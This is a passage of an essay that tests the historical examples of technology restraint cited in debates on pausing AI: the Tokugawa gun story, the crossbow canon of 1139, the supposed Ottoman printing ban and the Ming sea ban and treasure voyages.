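# How well the standard historical examples of technology restraint hold up

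## The argument about AI and the history it relies on

Societies have occasionally decided against technologies they could have developed or used. The rulers of Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868) restricted guns, Ming emperors banned private sea trade, and English hand-workers fought textile machinery. In the twentieth century, governments renounced biological weapons, and many outlawed human cloning. Since 2000, and much more since 2023, people arguing about artificial intelligence have cited these episodes as evidence on whether anyone could stop or slow the development of advanced AI if it proved dangerous enough to warrant that.

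The argument relies mainly on two terms. *Technological restraint* means that people who could develop or use a technology decide not to, or decide to do so less, for reasons other than its failing to work. This excludes people who never thought of an invention, people who lacked the means to build it, and engineers who dropped a design because it didn't work. Because doing less counts as restraint, the term covers partial measures such as quotas, and also the *moratorium*, a temporary halt, by agreement or by order, that leaves open whether the activity will resume.

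The opposing view, the *inevitability claim*, is that people will build any technology that is feasible and useful, whatever anyone decides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it carefully in 2009 as the "technology completion conjecture". *Differential Technology Development*, by Anders Sandberg of Oxford, takes the conjecture as a starting point. As quoted there, it holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It sets no date. One of Sandberg's illustrations is Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which Babbage conceived in the 1820s and engineers mostly completed in 1991. If a gap of some 170 years counts as confirming the conjecture, a ban of 250 years doesn't refute it. But people who insist that nobody can stop AI usually mean something much stronger, that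 no decision would hold it back even for the few decades that matter to those now alive. History can test this stronger claim but can hardly test the conjecture.

Writers use the same few episodes to support four different claims: that restraint has happened at least once, that it is common, that it never lasts, and that it would work for AI. These claims need very different evidence. One sound case is enough to show that restraint has happened, but it is almost no evidence of how common restraint is. Estimating that would require knowing how many attractive technologies people could have built, and nobody has that number. Showing that restraint never lasts would require knowing when each restraint ended, and some are still in force. Past cases, however many, cannot show that restraint would work for AI without a further argument that AI resembles them in the relevant ways.

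### How the examples came into the argument

Noel Perrin, an American professor concerned about nuclear weapons, turned the Japanese case into a general lesson about technology. His short book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) told how Japan learned to make excellent firearms in the sixteenth century and then went back to the sword. Kirkus Reviews presented the story at the time as "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin was more careful than some of his later readers. He conceded that Japan was "no exact analogy to the world's present dilemma about nuclear weapons", a line quoted in Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, a joint review of his book and a volume on nuclear war. But he did claim that progress is not a semi-divine force outside human control but "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop". A single case, if it is sound, is enough to refute the view that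 technology can never be stopped.

The historian Richard Watt saw the weakness in Perrin's argument straight away. In *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), he doubted that an unusual case from a long peace in a closed, feudal country could establish anything about technology in general. He also noted the example of inevitability thinking that Perrin had chosen to attack, the claim that once people learn how to alter DNA, they are bound to do it and will never stop. Writers on AI now cite restraint in altering human DNA as a separate example.

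Jared Diamond turned much the same doubt into a theory. His *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) brought the Japanese story to far more readers than Perrin had. In a talk, *How to Get Rich*, he argued that societies often drop useful technologies as a kind of fad, but that contact with neighbours usually reverses the mistake. When a European prince banned firearms, he said, either a neighbouring prince invaded or the first prince changed his mind and got guns again from across the border. Only an isolated country could keep such a ban going. The neighbouring prince is an *outside rival*, meaning a competitor who is not bound by the restraint and could gain by using the technology. Diamond's claim is therefore that restraint over a valuable technology can be permanent only where there is no outside rival. The mechanism is plausible and is probably the most influential idea in the debate. His evidence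 about Europe is thin, though. He names none of the princes, and at the decisive point he tells his audience "you can guess what happened".

Unlike Perrin and Diamond, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was writing about computers. In the *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might all produce things that copy themselves, and that no shield against them would work in time. He thought the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a recent precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to stop developing biological weapons, which he called a "shining example". By his account, the country gave them up because making them would take an enormous effort,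 after which hostile states and terrorists could easily copy them, so it was safer never to do the work.

Joy acknowledged that the hard part would be *verification*, which is how parties to a restraint can tell whether the others are keeping it. Verification becomes more difficult as forbidden work comes to look more like legitimate work. He thought the problem had been simpler in 1945, because the military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable and radioactivity is easy to measure. The new technologies, he argued, would need inspection on an unprecedented scale, much of it inside private companies. Within months, Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

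The inevitability side had little data until Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, looked for some. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, a post on his blog The Technium, he described searching for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years. He counted only official bans on a specific technology by a whole culture, religious group or nation, and found about 40. He concluded that such bans are rare and hard to enforce, and that they don't last much longer than the technology would have lasted before something better replaced it. "Prohibitions are in effect postponements," he wrote, in a line that people have long quoted. The longest on his list were Ming China's ban on exploration ships (three centuries), a ban on silk reeling in Italy (two centuries) and Japan's ban on guns (one century).

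Kelly's survey is the closest thing the debate has to a count of past bans. Its argument rests on a chart of bans that have ended, which plots how long each one lasted against the year it began and shows bans getting shorter over time. Because the chart leaves out bans still in force, a ban from 1990 appears only if it ended within a couple of decades, while a ban from 1500 could have lasted up to about five centuries. The durations would therefore slope downwards even if bans had not become more fragile, and the claim that bans "never last" is partly a product of leaving out the ones that have lasted so far. Kelly also allows that whether bans worked while they were in force is much harder to answer.

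Kelly (2010) took a milder position in his book, *What Technology Wants*. He argued that technology's long trends are inevitable "only in the long term", and that people's choices can slow and postpone them, as a dam can hold back water for centuries. Fake (2011), in *Technology is both constructive and destructive*, dropped this qualification and took from the book that people will inevitably adopt new technologies "no matter which Shogun bans guns". Accounts also differ on how long the shogun's ban lasted. Kelly gives one century, Kirkus Reviews more than two, and Rain nearly three.

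Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, compiled the counter-survey. His *Paths Untaken* (2022), written for Verfassungsblog's legal audience, defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology, and lists just over twenty candidates. Some are delays. Weavers went some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which nobody thought of until 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. American buyers in the early 1900s came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapon and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles. Early investment in symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, may have set back neural networks by decades.

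The other candidates are technologies that people envisioned, and in some cases began developing, before dropping them. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never carried out. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network similar to the internet. Nuclear-powered aircraft and French hovertrains were also abandoned, and in the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

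A good part of the first group falls outside the definition of restraint given above. Nobody decided against the flying shuttle. The electric cars of 1905 had poor batteries, so buyers had a practical reason to choose petrol. The sawmills are a stranger case, because investors were obeying a law they wrongly believed existed. The second group is stronger but mixed, as Maas himself says. In some cases the people in charge thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In others the cause was political instability or haggling. He finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". He concludes that restraint has been more frequent than a calculation of rational interests would predict, and than people at the time often expected, but that the record is no blueprint for AI,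 which lacks several of the features that helped in the past.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, went further that December. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued against the common view that technological development is inevitable. First, she argued, people have no economic incentive to build a machine that would do them more harm than good, and anyone pessimistic enough about AI should see it as such a machine. Second, people hold back even technologies that have real value. She listed medical research, nuclear energy, fracking, genetic modification, human cloning, geoengineering and several others as fields where research or uptake seems drastically slower than it could be because of concern about safety or ethics. Some of this restraint happened without any agreement between countries, and her main example was human reproductive technology.

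Grace also cited penicillin, which nobody was trying to stop. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace reasoned that if something so valuable could go undeveloped for eleven years, then economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". She claims that *slowing* technology out of caution is common, and supports this with a list of what she describes as guesses about value, which are not based on measurement. AI Impacts later examined some of these cases more closely, and its *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* drew a narrower lesson from them, that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading.

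The argument left specialist circles in March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, with an open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Its historical evidence consists of one sentence and a footnote. The sentence is "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects", and the footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (work that makes a germ more dangerous in order to study it) and eugenics. The letter then says "We can do so here", but gives no argument for moving from the claim that restraint has happened to the claim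 that it would work for AI. Eugenics is also an awkward example, because it is more a policy than a technology, and several governments practised it for decades before they dropped it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, used the examples more precisely. In *Close the Gates*, an essay he first circulated in 2023, Aguirre (2024) named cloning, germline engineering, eugenics and advanced bioweapons as technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing, and argued that it should make a similar choice about AI much beyond the systems of the day. He treated whether humanity *could* do so as a separate question, for which he relied on technical means, above all a hard limit on the computation used to train any one system.

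Opponents of the pause also cited a historical precedent. A 2023 article on the website Human Progress answered the letter with the example of Ming China, whose rulers restricted private seafaring and, according to the article, burned Admiral Zheng He's great fleet out of fear of disorder, leaving Europe to overtake them. The article warned that a pause on AI might likewise set the United States back by decades. The Ming example usually appears in arguments about AI as a warning against restriction. This warning conflicts with the inevitability claim, because it requires that the Ming restrictions held and kept back something valuable for a very long time. A believer in inevitability can reply that Europe, an outside rival of the kind Diamond describes, built the ships instead. But the lesson is then that a country loses by acting alone, rather than that restraint is futile. Sandberg considers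 the content, length and effect of the Ming restrictions highly debatable.

The best-known book on the subject, *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023), relies mainly on examples of failure. It defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Its opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, the failures include Elizabeth I's resistance to knitting machines and the Ottoman ban on printing, and the only success, a partial one, is nuclear weapons. A reviewer for Æther, a US Air Force journal, complained that Suleyman undermines his own call to action by stressing how often containment has failed. The Ottoman example may also be unreliable, since Sandberg finds little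 evidence for any comprehensive ban and suspects that the story is a European one about Ottoman backwardness.

By 2025, debate over the examples followed a standard pattern. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) lists biological weapons, nuclear testing and human cloning under the heading "Existence Proofs For Restraint". It concludes that "inevitable" is a choice, not a physical law, while granting that the analogies are imperfect. The heading is apt, because one sound case is enough for an existence proof. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, replied in a comment that did not dispute the history. He wrote that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies, but that if the United States slowed down alone, it would shrink its lead and leave everyone less slack for safety work when slack matters most. He compared this to NATO destroying all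 its nuclear weapons at once and then facing extortion from Russia and China. He favoured an agreement between states. Another commenter objected that a rival that copies the leader's models and smuggles its chips would slow down too. Shulman agreed in part but still expected the gap to close.

The Future of Life Institute raised its demand from a six-month pause to a prohibition. Its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, which has more than 134,000 signatures by the institute's own count, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. In March 2026 the institute followed this with a Pro-Human AI Declaration, in which a wider coalition demanded that AI serve people and not replace them. The case for a six-month pause needed only evidence that restraint can happen,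 but the case for a prohibition with no end date needs evidence that it can last, perhaps for decades, despite growing reasons to break it. The older examples are still used as well. *Resistance is futile, or is it?* (thecis.ca, 2025) uses the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, alongside Japan's guns to show that resistance has slowed new technology, and occasionally stopped it, more than people recognise.

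### Missing cases and false ones

All these lists depend on surviving records, which Maas argues are lopsided. People remember dangerous new weapons and arms treaties that collapse. A weapon that a committee considered and turned down becomes an obscure footnote at most, and only if someone recorded the discussion and the record was later opened. Historians therefore never learn of some refusals. In other cases, the technology is so absent today that nobody suspects it was ever a real option. Even when a record survives, later readers tend to misread it. They assume that a technology a state gave up can't have been promising, because otherwise the state would have raced to develop it. Maas infers that people underestimate how common restraint has been, and that his own list may be too short.

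The reasoning is sound, but it gives no way to estimate how many cases are missing. It therefore justifies a wider margin of uncertainty on the upper side, but not any particular figure.

The opposite error is to mistake a lack of demand, or a technology that never worked well, for restraint. Kelly remarks that an unwanted technology is often "simply that: unwanted". Sandberg thinks the bans on human reproductive cloning have succeeded only because demand is very low. Grace lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons as valuable technologies, but adds in brackets that maybe these just aren't useful. Both errors can arise in a single case. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, while Sandberg points out that cloud seeding in Vietnam was limited and unreliable, and that militarily useful weather modification still does not exist. The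 same doubt applies even to Joy's shining example, the United States' renunciation of biological weapons. If the country really was safer without them, it is fair to ask how much it gave up.

Even if these errors cancelled out in the total, the list of restraints could still mislead. In an invented example, people could have built 100 attractive technologies, but built 80 and held back from 20. Records survive for all 80 but for only 8 of the refusals, and historians mistakenly count 12 unattractive technologies as restraints. The record then shows 20 restraints out of 100 cases, which gives the correct rate of 20 per cent. But 12 of those 20 are not restraint at all, so anyone who studied them to learn what makes restraint succeed would mostly be learning what makes a technology unattractive. Each case therefore needs checking on its own before anyone tries to improve the total.

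### Five tests

Five questions sort the cases.

1. Existence: did anyone actually decide on the restraint? A statute, an order, a treaty or a documented agreement counts. A story that first turns up centuries later does not.
2. Behaviour: did people build or use less of the technology afterwards?
3. Temptation: what did they give up? *Temptation* is the benefit an actor could realistically have gained from the technology, judged by what that actor knew at the time and not by how the technology turned out.
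4. Cause: did the restraint bring about the result that writers credit to it, or would much the same have happened without it?
5. Duration: how long did it hold, and did it go on holding once somebody had a strong reason to break it?

A case that passes the first four tests refutes the claim that restraint never happens, even if the restraint lasted only ten years. The fifth test matters to anyone who claims that restraint never lasts, or who wants an open-ended prohibition. The Ming warning depends most on the fourth, because it holds only if the sea ban, rather than something else about China or Europe, explains why China fell behind. Examples most often fail the temptation test, which is also the most relevant to AI because few people doubt that people want AI.

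Suppose that in 1830 the council of a small river port bans steam ferries to protect its oarsmen. The case passes on existence, because the statute is still in the town archive, and on behaviour, because the harbour register lists no steam ferry before 1855. It fails on temptation. The port has to bring in its coal by cart, and a shipbuilder's estimate from 1832 puts the cost of a crossing by steam at three times the cost of rowing, so no ferry owner has anything to gain from an engine. It also fails on cause, because the owners would have kept to oars without the statute. When a railway brings cheap coal in 1855, the owners petition and the council repeals the ban within the year. A writer who checked only existence and behaviour could report a 25-year ban that worked, although the owners had a reason to break it only in its last few months.

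## The crossbow and the Ottoman printing press, two bans cited as failures

The medieval Church did ban crossbows, along with ordinary bows, but there is no good evidence that anyone enforced the ban. The Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed. These are two of the oldest examples in the debate, and they are usually cited as proof that bans fail. In the standard accounts, Europe's armies went on using the crossbow despite the Church's ban, and Ottoman sultans forbade printing and their empire fell behind Europe. Suleyman also uses the printing example.

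### What the Lateran council forbade

In April 1139 Pope Innocent II opened the Second Lateran Council in Rome, where nearly a thousand senior churchmen issued thirty canons, or church laws. Canon 29, a single sentence, forbids anyone to use the "deadly and God-detested art" (Father Schroeder's translation, on Fordham University's *Tenth Ecumenical Council*) of slingers and archers against Christians and Catholics. The penalty is anathema, a solemn exclusion from the Church.

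Translators disagree about the word "slingers". Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of past weapons bans, quote a version that has "crossbowmen" instead, and Una Voce Canada's church history *The Second General Council of the Lateran* (2017) takes the weapon to be the catapult. The Latin word is *ballistarii*, from the name of a Roman siege engine, but by the twelfth century it normally meant crossbowmen. The canon gives no reasons, and it doesn't restrict making, selling or owning the weapons. Later accounts have added to it. The Fitzwilliam Museum's *The Crossbow in Battle* says the Church declared the crossbow "unfit for Christians", but that phrase is not in the canon.

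Schroeder doubted that the canon was about war. He thought it referred to a kind of tournament in which men shot arrows and other missiles for a wager, and that Pope Urban II had condemned the same practice in 1097. If he was right, the armies that kept using crossbows never broke the rule. But the words "against Christians" fit a battle much better than a shooting match, and the council had already dealt with tournaments in canon 14. Medieval church lawyers also discussed canon 29 as a rule about war, as Marek (2023) shows in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish study of the ban.

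Scharre and Lamberth think the motive was probably political. A crossbow allowed a commoner with little training to kill an armoured knight, so the ruling class hated it. They reject the rival theory, that people objected to killing from a distance, because armies had long used ordinary bows without objection. Yet the sentence they quote is itself an objection to archers, and Marek cites an earlier one, an English synod of 1076 that set archers their own penance of three periods of forty days. The political theory therefore explains at most half of the canon.

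Marek's own explanation, which covers both weapons, is that the canon was part of a long effort by the Church to limit war among Christians. The same council ordered fighting to stop from Wednesday evening to Monday morning every week, and throughout Advent and Lent.

The canon never protected non-Christians, and canon lawyers soon disputed how far it protected Christians. Raymond of Peñafort, who put it into the Church's official law collection of 1234, thought it applied even in a just war, roughly one that a lawful ruler fights in self-defence or to right a wrong. Many other canon lawyers held that every means was lawful in a just war. John of Freiburg, whose manual for confessors appeared before 1298, limited the ban to unjust wars. Few rulers believe their own wars are unjust, so this reading left the ban with very little practical effect.

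### Whether anyone obeyed it

Rulers bought crossbows in large numbers. Marek's figures, mostly from the military historian Philippe Contamine, include 84 mounted crossbowmen in King John's service in 1200, 1,500 crossbowmen on foot whom the cities of the Lombard League agreed to raise in 1231, and 2,000 crossbows that Philip the Fair of France ordered for a war in Aquitaine in 1295. Even Pope Gregory IX, who had issued the law collection containing the ban in 1234, accepted the service of 40 knights and 10 mounted crossbowmen from the count of Provence in 1239. Ordinary archery flourished too. An English statute of 1389 told servants and labourers to give up football and dice and practise with the bow on Sundays and feast days.

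The ban may have had a temporary effect. The chronicler William the Breton wrote that crossbows were very rare in France until Richard I of England spread their use there from about 1185. If he was right, crossbow use could have declined for some decades after the council. But rarity after 1139 doesn't show a decline unless crossbows were more common before, and armies never stopped using archers. Scharre and Lamberth allow that the ban may have caused a fleeting pause, but still call it "a total failure".

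According to the canonist Huguccio, the anathema did not fall on an offender automatically, so a judge had to impose it. Neither Marek nor Scharre and Lamberth record a case in which a judge did. Some modern writers say that one ruler, Conrad III of Germany, obeyed the ban and kept crossbows out of his armies for thirteen years. That story should be treated with caution because it concerns only crossbows, while the canon also covered ordinary bows.

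The council's ban on tournaments is a better example of a failed ban, because the Church repeatedly tried to stop tournaments, while there is little sign that it tried to stop the use of the bow and crossbow. Canon 14 denied Christian burial to anyone killed in a tournament, and later councils adopted harsher measures in 1215 and 1245. Schroeder notes that tournaments still became more popular and died out only in the sixteenth century.

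### The sultans' decrees

The usual story of Ottoman printing is that Sultan Bayezid II banned it in 1485, on pain of death, and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. In this account, the ban lasted until 1727, when Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, to open a press in Istanbul. History of Information's *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing* dates the first ban to 1484, and other accounts date it to 1483. Writers on AI repeat the story confidently. You On AI Field Guide's *The Ottoman Printing Ban* calls the ban's failure "settled history" and says historians have documented the decree extensively.

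While reading for a graduate exam in 2010–11, Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of the Middle East, came across the supposed Ottoman ban on printing. She had read many Ottoman decrees but had never seen this one mentioned, so she went looking for it, according to a tribute by her teacher, the book historian Ann Blair (Blair (2023), *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*). Her search led to Schwartz (2017), *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, which treats the ban as a rumour and traces it to its source.

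Historians had mentioned four decrees on printing, but Schwartz found no text of the two supposed bans, Bayezid's and Selim's. The other two survive, and neither is a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been seizing their stock and paying little or nothing for it. In his decree of 1727, Ahmed gave Müteferrika permission to print and praised printing for turning one volume into several thousand accurate copies.

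The earliest source Schwartz found for the bans is a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a Franciscan priest and geographer. Thevet wrote that Bayezid had forbidden the Turks in 1483, on pain of death, to use printed books, and that Selim had confirmed the order in 1515. He wrote a century after the first order and cited no document. Blair calls him "colorful and unreliable". He had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic, and the real writer of one of his travel books sued him for taking the credit. The passage contains at least one mistake. Thevet lists the Armenians among the peoples who made books only by hand, but Ekinci, who writes on Ottoman history, says Armenians opened a press in Istanbul in 1567. In the late eighteenth century, an official of the French royal library cited Selim's order again, from manuscript notes that nobody has identified. Schwartz suspected that these notes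 also went back to Thevet.

Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, a better-placed witness, denied that there was a ban. He had fought the Ottomans, lived among their soldiers as a prisoner and knew their language, and he later ran his own press in Bologna. He wrote that the Turks did not print their books, but that this was not because anyone prohibited it, "as is commonly believed", so the rumour was evidently well established by his time.

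Blair summarizes Schwartz as arguing that the story of the Ottoman ban lasted because Europeans liked a tale of Eastern backwardness and nineteenth-century Ottoman reformers could use it to argue for limiting the influence of religion. In the twentieth century the historian Bernard Lewis gave it his authority.

### The case that remains for a ban

Schwartz showed that the surviving evidence does not support the story, but she did not prove that no sultan ever issued such an order. Pearse presses this point in *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009), a blog post he later updated to take in her article. He asks how many decrees of any kind survive from the reigns of Bayezid and Selim, since the absence of these two means little if most are lost. He also argues that printing did not take place before 1727, although foreigners kept proposing it, and concludes that there was "a ban in practical effect".

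The first argument is fair, but the second assumes what it needs to prove. A ban could explain the absence of an industry, but so could some other obstacle or a lack of demand. Printing also existed in the empire. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, records Hebrew printing on Ottoman soil before 1500, followed by Armenian, Greek and Arab Christian presses. Ekinci dates the first Greek press in Istanbul to 1627. If there was a ban, it must have applied only to Muslims or only to certain languages.

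Some evidence points to a ban of that narrower kind. The French traveller Nicolas de Nicolay, whose book appeared in English in 1585, reported that Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal had set up presses and printed in Greek, Latin, Italian, Spanish and Hebrew, but "are not permitted to print the Turkie or Arabian tongue". The historian John-Paul Ghobrial reads this as a limit on what non-Muslims could print in the language of their rulers. Nicolay's report is the best evidence for any restriction, and the restriction it describes would be much weaker than a death penalty for using printed books.

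Müteferrika's press never printed religious books, and some historians say that the authorities strictly forbade it. Sabev considers it unclear whether they did or whether the printers, who wanted to publish history, geography and science, never planned to print any. According to the decree of 1727, Müteferrika himself left religious law, theology and commentary on the Koran out of his request for permission, but he may have done so because he expected a refusal.

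### Why printing in Turkish came late

Marsigli's explanation was that the Turks did not want to deprive Istanbul's copyists of their living. He wrote that they had said so to the Christians and Jews who hoped to profit from introducing the press. His figure of 90,000 copyists is hard to believe for one city, but the trade was clearly large. Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq, the Habsburg ambassador, had given a religious reason in 1560. He thought no nation was readier than the Turks to adopt useful foreign inventions, such as cannon, but said they believed their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. Ekinci adds that Turkish readers preferred handwritten books.

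Cost was another obstacle. Arabic letters join up, and most change shape depending on their position in a word, so a printer needs several hundred different pieces of type and much more labour to set them. Printing was still possible, and the Medici press in Rome published Euclid in Arabic in 1594, with Murad's decree at the back of the book.

Printing grew slowly after the sultan permitted it in Istanbul in 1727, and this is the best guide to how much any earlier ban mattered. If a ban had been holding back a public eager for printed books, the permit should have led to many of them. Müteferrika printed no more than about sixteen works before he died in the 1740s, according to an 1848 magazine that Pearse quotes. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, describes an environment that was not ready for the press, and dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to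 the nineteenth century. In Cairo, the first Ottoman city with a lasting print culture, the government began printing in the 1820s, but private firms did not print for profit until the 1850s, over a century after the Istanbul permit, according to Schwartz's dissertation, *Meaningful Mediums*. Demand for printed books was evidently weak for most of that time, whatever the law had been before.

### What these cases can show about failure

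A ban's failure tells us something about bans only if someone issued the ban and tried to enforce it, and people then defied it or forced its repeal. Canon 29 was issued, but apparently no one tried to enforce it. It shows that an unenforced declaration did not stop rulers from using a weapon they valued, but not what a serious attempt would have achieved. The Ottoman printing ban shows neither, because no sultan issued the decree.

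The Ottoman ban would be a strange example of failure even if the story were true. In the usual telling, it kept Turkish printing out of the empire for 242 years, and it failed only in the sense that it harmed the empire. The crossbow ban failed in the sense that everyone ignored it. The Ottoman ban, if genuine, would be among the strongest evidence against the view that nobody can stop a technology, yet some writers cite it alongside the crossbow ban to support that view.

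Doubtful bans therefore distort any count. Suppose a survey lists ten bans and finds that six failed, a failure rate of 60 per cent. If one of the six was never enforced and another never existed, removing both leaves four failures out of eight, or 50 per cent. A survey of how long bans last would make the opposite error, crediting the sultans with more than two centuries of successful prohibition.

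Canon 29 passes two of the five tests, existence and temptation. Rulers ordered crossbows by the thousand, so they plainly wanted them. The canon fails the behaviour test, apart from a possible lull in France, so there is no restraint whose cause or duration could be measured.

Current evidence does not establish that the sultans issued decrees banning printing, though a narrower rule against Jewish printers using Turkish or Arabic is plausible. We cannot test whether a ban changed behaviour, because there was no earlier Turkish printing to compare against. The temptation to print was modest, since a few outsiders saw a profit in it but most readers seem not to have wanted printed works. Printing also started slowly after 1727, which is evidence against a ban being the main cause of the delay. Without a reliable starting date, we cannot tell how long any restriction lasted.

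## Ming China's treasure voyages and its ban on private sea trade, 1371 to 1567

Many Ming orders about the sea survive, whereas nobody has found the text of the Ottoman printing bans. Between 1371 and 1567 the court of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) issued at least 61 orders restricting what its subjects could do at sea, most of which appear in the *Veritable Records*, the court's own chronicle. The problem with this example is that the popular story, in which China built the world's greatest fleet, burned it and banned ocean-going ships, merges three separate things.

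One is the state voyages of 1405 to 1433, in which fleets under the eunuch admiral Zheng He sailed to India, Arabia and East Africa. Another is the *sea ban* (haijin), the dynasty's prohibitions on private overseas sailing and trade, which began in 1371, before the voyages. The third is scattered rules about large ships, some for private owners and some for the navy.

### What the court forbade, and when

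*Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450* (Siu 2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis, lists the orders on private sailing by date. The earliest on record, from the last month of 1371, directed the commander in Zhejiang province to "continue prohibiting" it, so there was probably an older, unrecorded ban. The orders about the state's own ships come from an article, *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu 2023). Two more rules on private ships and the terms of the 1567 opening come from *Oceans of History, Seas of Change* (Zurndorfer 2016), a review of recent research.

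| Year | What the court ordered | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1371 | No private sailing overseas, no contact with foreign states | Private trade |
| 1384 | No coastal fishing (lifted in 1437) | Private sailing |
| 1390 | No export of gold or silver | Private trade |
| 1394 | No private dealing in foreign goods | Private trade |
| 1404 | No building or owning of sea-going ships | Private ships |
| 1421 | No more voyages, no new sea-going ships | State fleet |
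| 1424 | No more voyages, after a brief resumption | State fleet |
| 1435 | Voyages cancelled, sea-going ships broken up or converted | State fleet |
| 1449, 1459, 1460 | Ban on private sailing repeated | Private trade |
| 1525 | No two-masted ships | Private ships |
| 1551 | No fishing boats | Private ships |
| 1567 | Private voyages allowed under licence, except to Japan | Private trade |

The dynasty's law code also prohibited the export of horses, weapons, coins and silk, and set the death penalty for travellers who leaked information to foreigners. It allowed shipping along the Chinese coast. Most of these rules restricted trade and travel, and only a few restricted ships themselves. None of them matches the three-century ban on exploration ships listed in Kevin Kelly's survey of prohibitions, and a ban that long would have outlasted the dynasty.

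Historians have usually attributed the sea ban to piracy, diplomacy or a Confucian dislike of commerce. Siu accepts that security and diplomacy mattered but adds other motives, including keeping gunpowder technology from foreigners. Above all, Siu argues, the court wanted revenue, since it traded overseas itself and would earn more if its subjects could not compete.

The revenue motive helps to explain why the ban and the fleet went together. The emperor who sent out most of the fleets enforced the ban on private sailing strictly, and the court loosened it after the voyages ended. In 1431, with the last expedition under way, the emperor's grandson refused a request from Zhejiang to let people fish in coastal waters. In 1437, the court granted the same request from another region. This record conflicts with the account in Human Progress, which presents the destruction of Zheng He's fleet as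 the most notable expression of the ban.

### Who paid for the voyages

The standard explanation is that the voyages ended because they cost too much. Siu agrees that the quarrel was about money but thinks it was mainly about who paid and who kept the proceeds.

Early Ming emperors shared a set of storehouses with their officials. Palace eunuchs held the keys, and the officials kept the accounts. This worked under the first emperor, who was as thrifty as his officials. The third emperor, Yongle, had seized the throne from his nephew and had expensive plans. He built a new capital at Beijing, rebuilt the Grand Canal to supply it, annexed Annam (now northern Vietnam) and sent five expeditions against the Mongols.

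Yongle put eunuchs in charge of the storehouses and the fleets, and gave the fleet commanders special edicts that let them draw money and goods directly. Whatever they brought home went into these storehouses, and officials could use it only with the emperor's permission. The officials therefore had to fund each voyage but received almost none of the return. To pay for the voyages and the emperor's other projects, they printed money, raised levies and bought materials at artificially low prices.

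Siu thinks the court as a whole made a profit, and puts its gross margin on pepper at 700 to 1,900 per cent or more. That isn't enough to overturn the usual view that the voyages lost money, because the gross profit on one spice might not have covered the cost of the ships and crews. But there was clearly a great deal of pepper. In 1436 officials, who had to write in the name of the nine-year-old emperor, asked a eunuch commander in Nanjing to hand over three million catties (roughly 1,800 tonnes) of pepper and sappanwood, a dyewood.

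According to Siu, the voyages took only a small part of the government's budget, but the precedent alarmed the officials. If the emperor could spend without seeing the bills, he and his successors could do the same with any project they liked.

The officials got their first chance to stop the voyages in 1421, when lightning burned down three new palace halls. Yongle took the fire as a warning from Heaven and invited criticism. His officials didn't dare attack his whole programme, so they attacked the voyages, and he ordered a halt to them and to the building of sea-going ships. He also imprisoned leading critics. He restarted the voyages early in 1424 and died six months later. His son, who owed the throne to the officials' support, cancelled them in his first decree but died within a year. The next emperor, Xuande, revived them in 1430, immediately after the death of Xia Yuanji, who had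 run the empire's finances for three decades and strongly opposed the voyages. Zheng He's seventh expedition sailed early in 1431.

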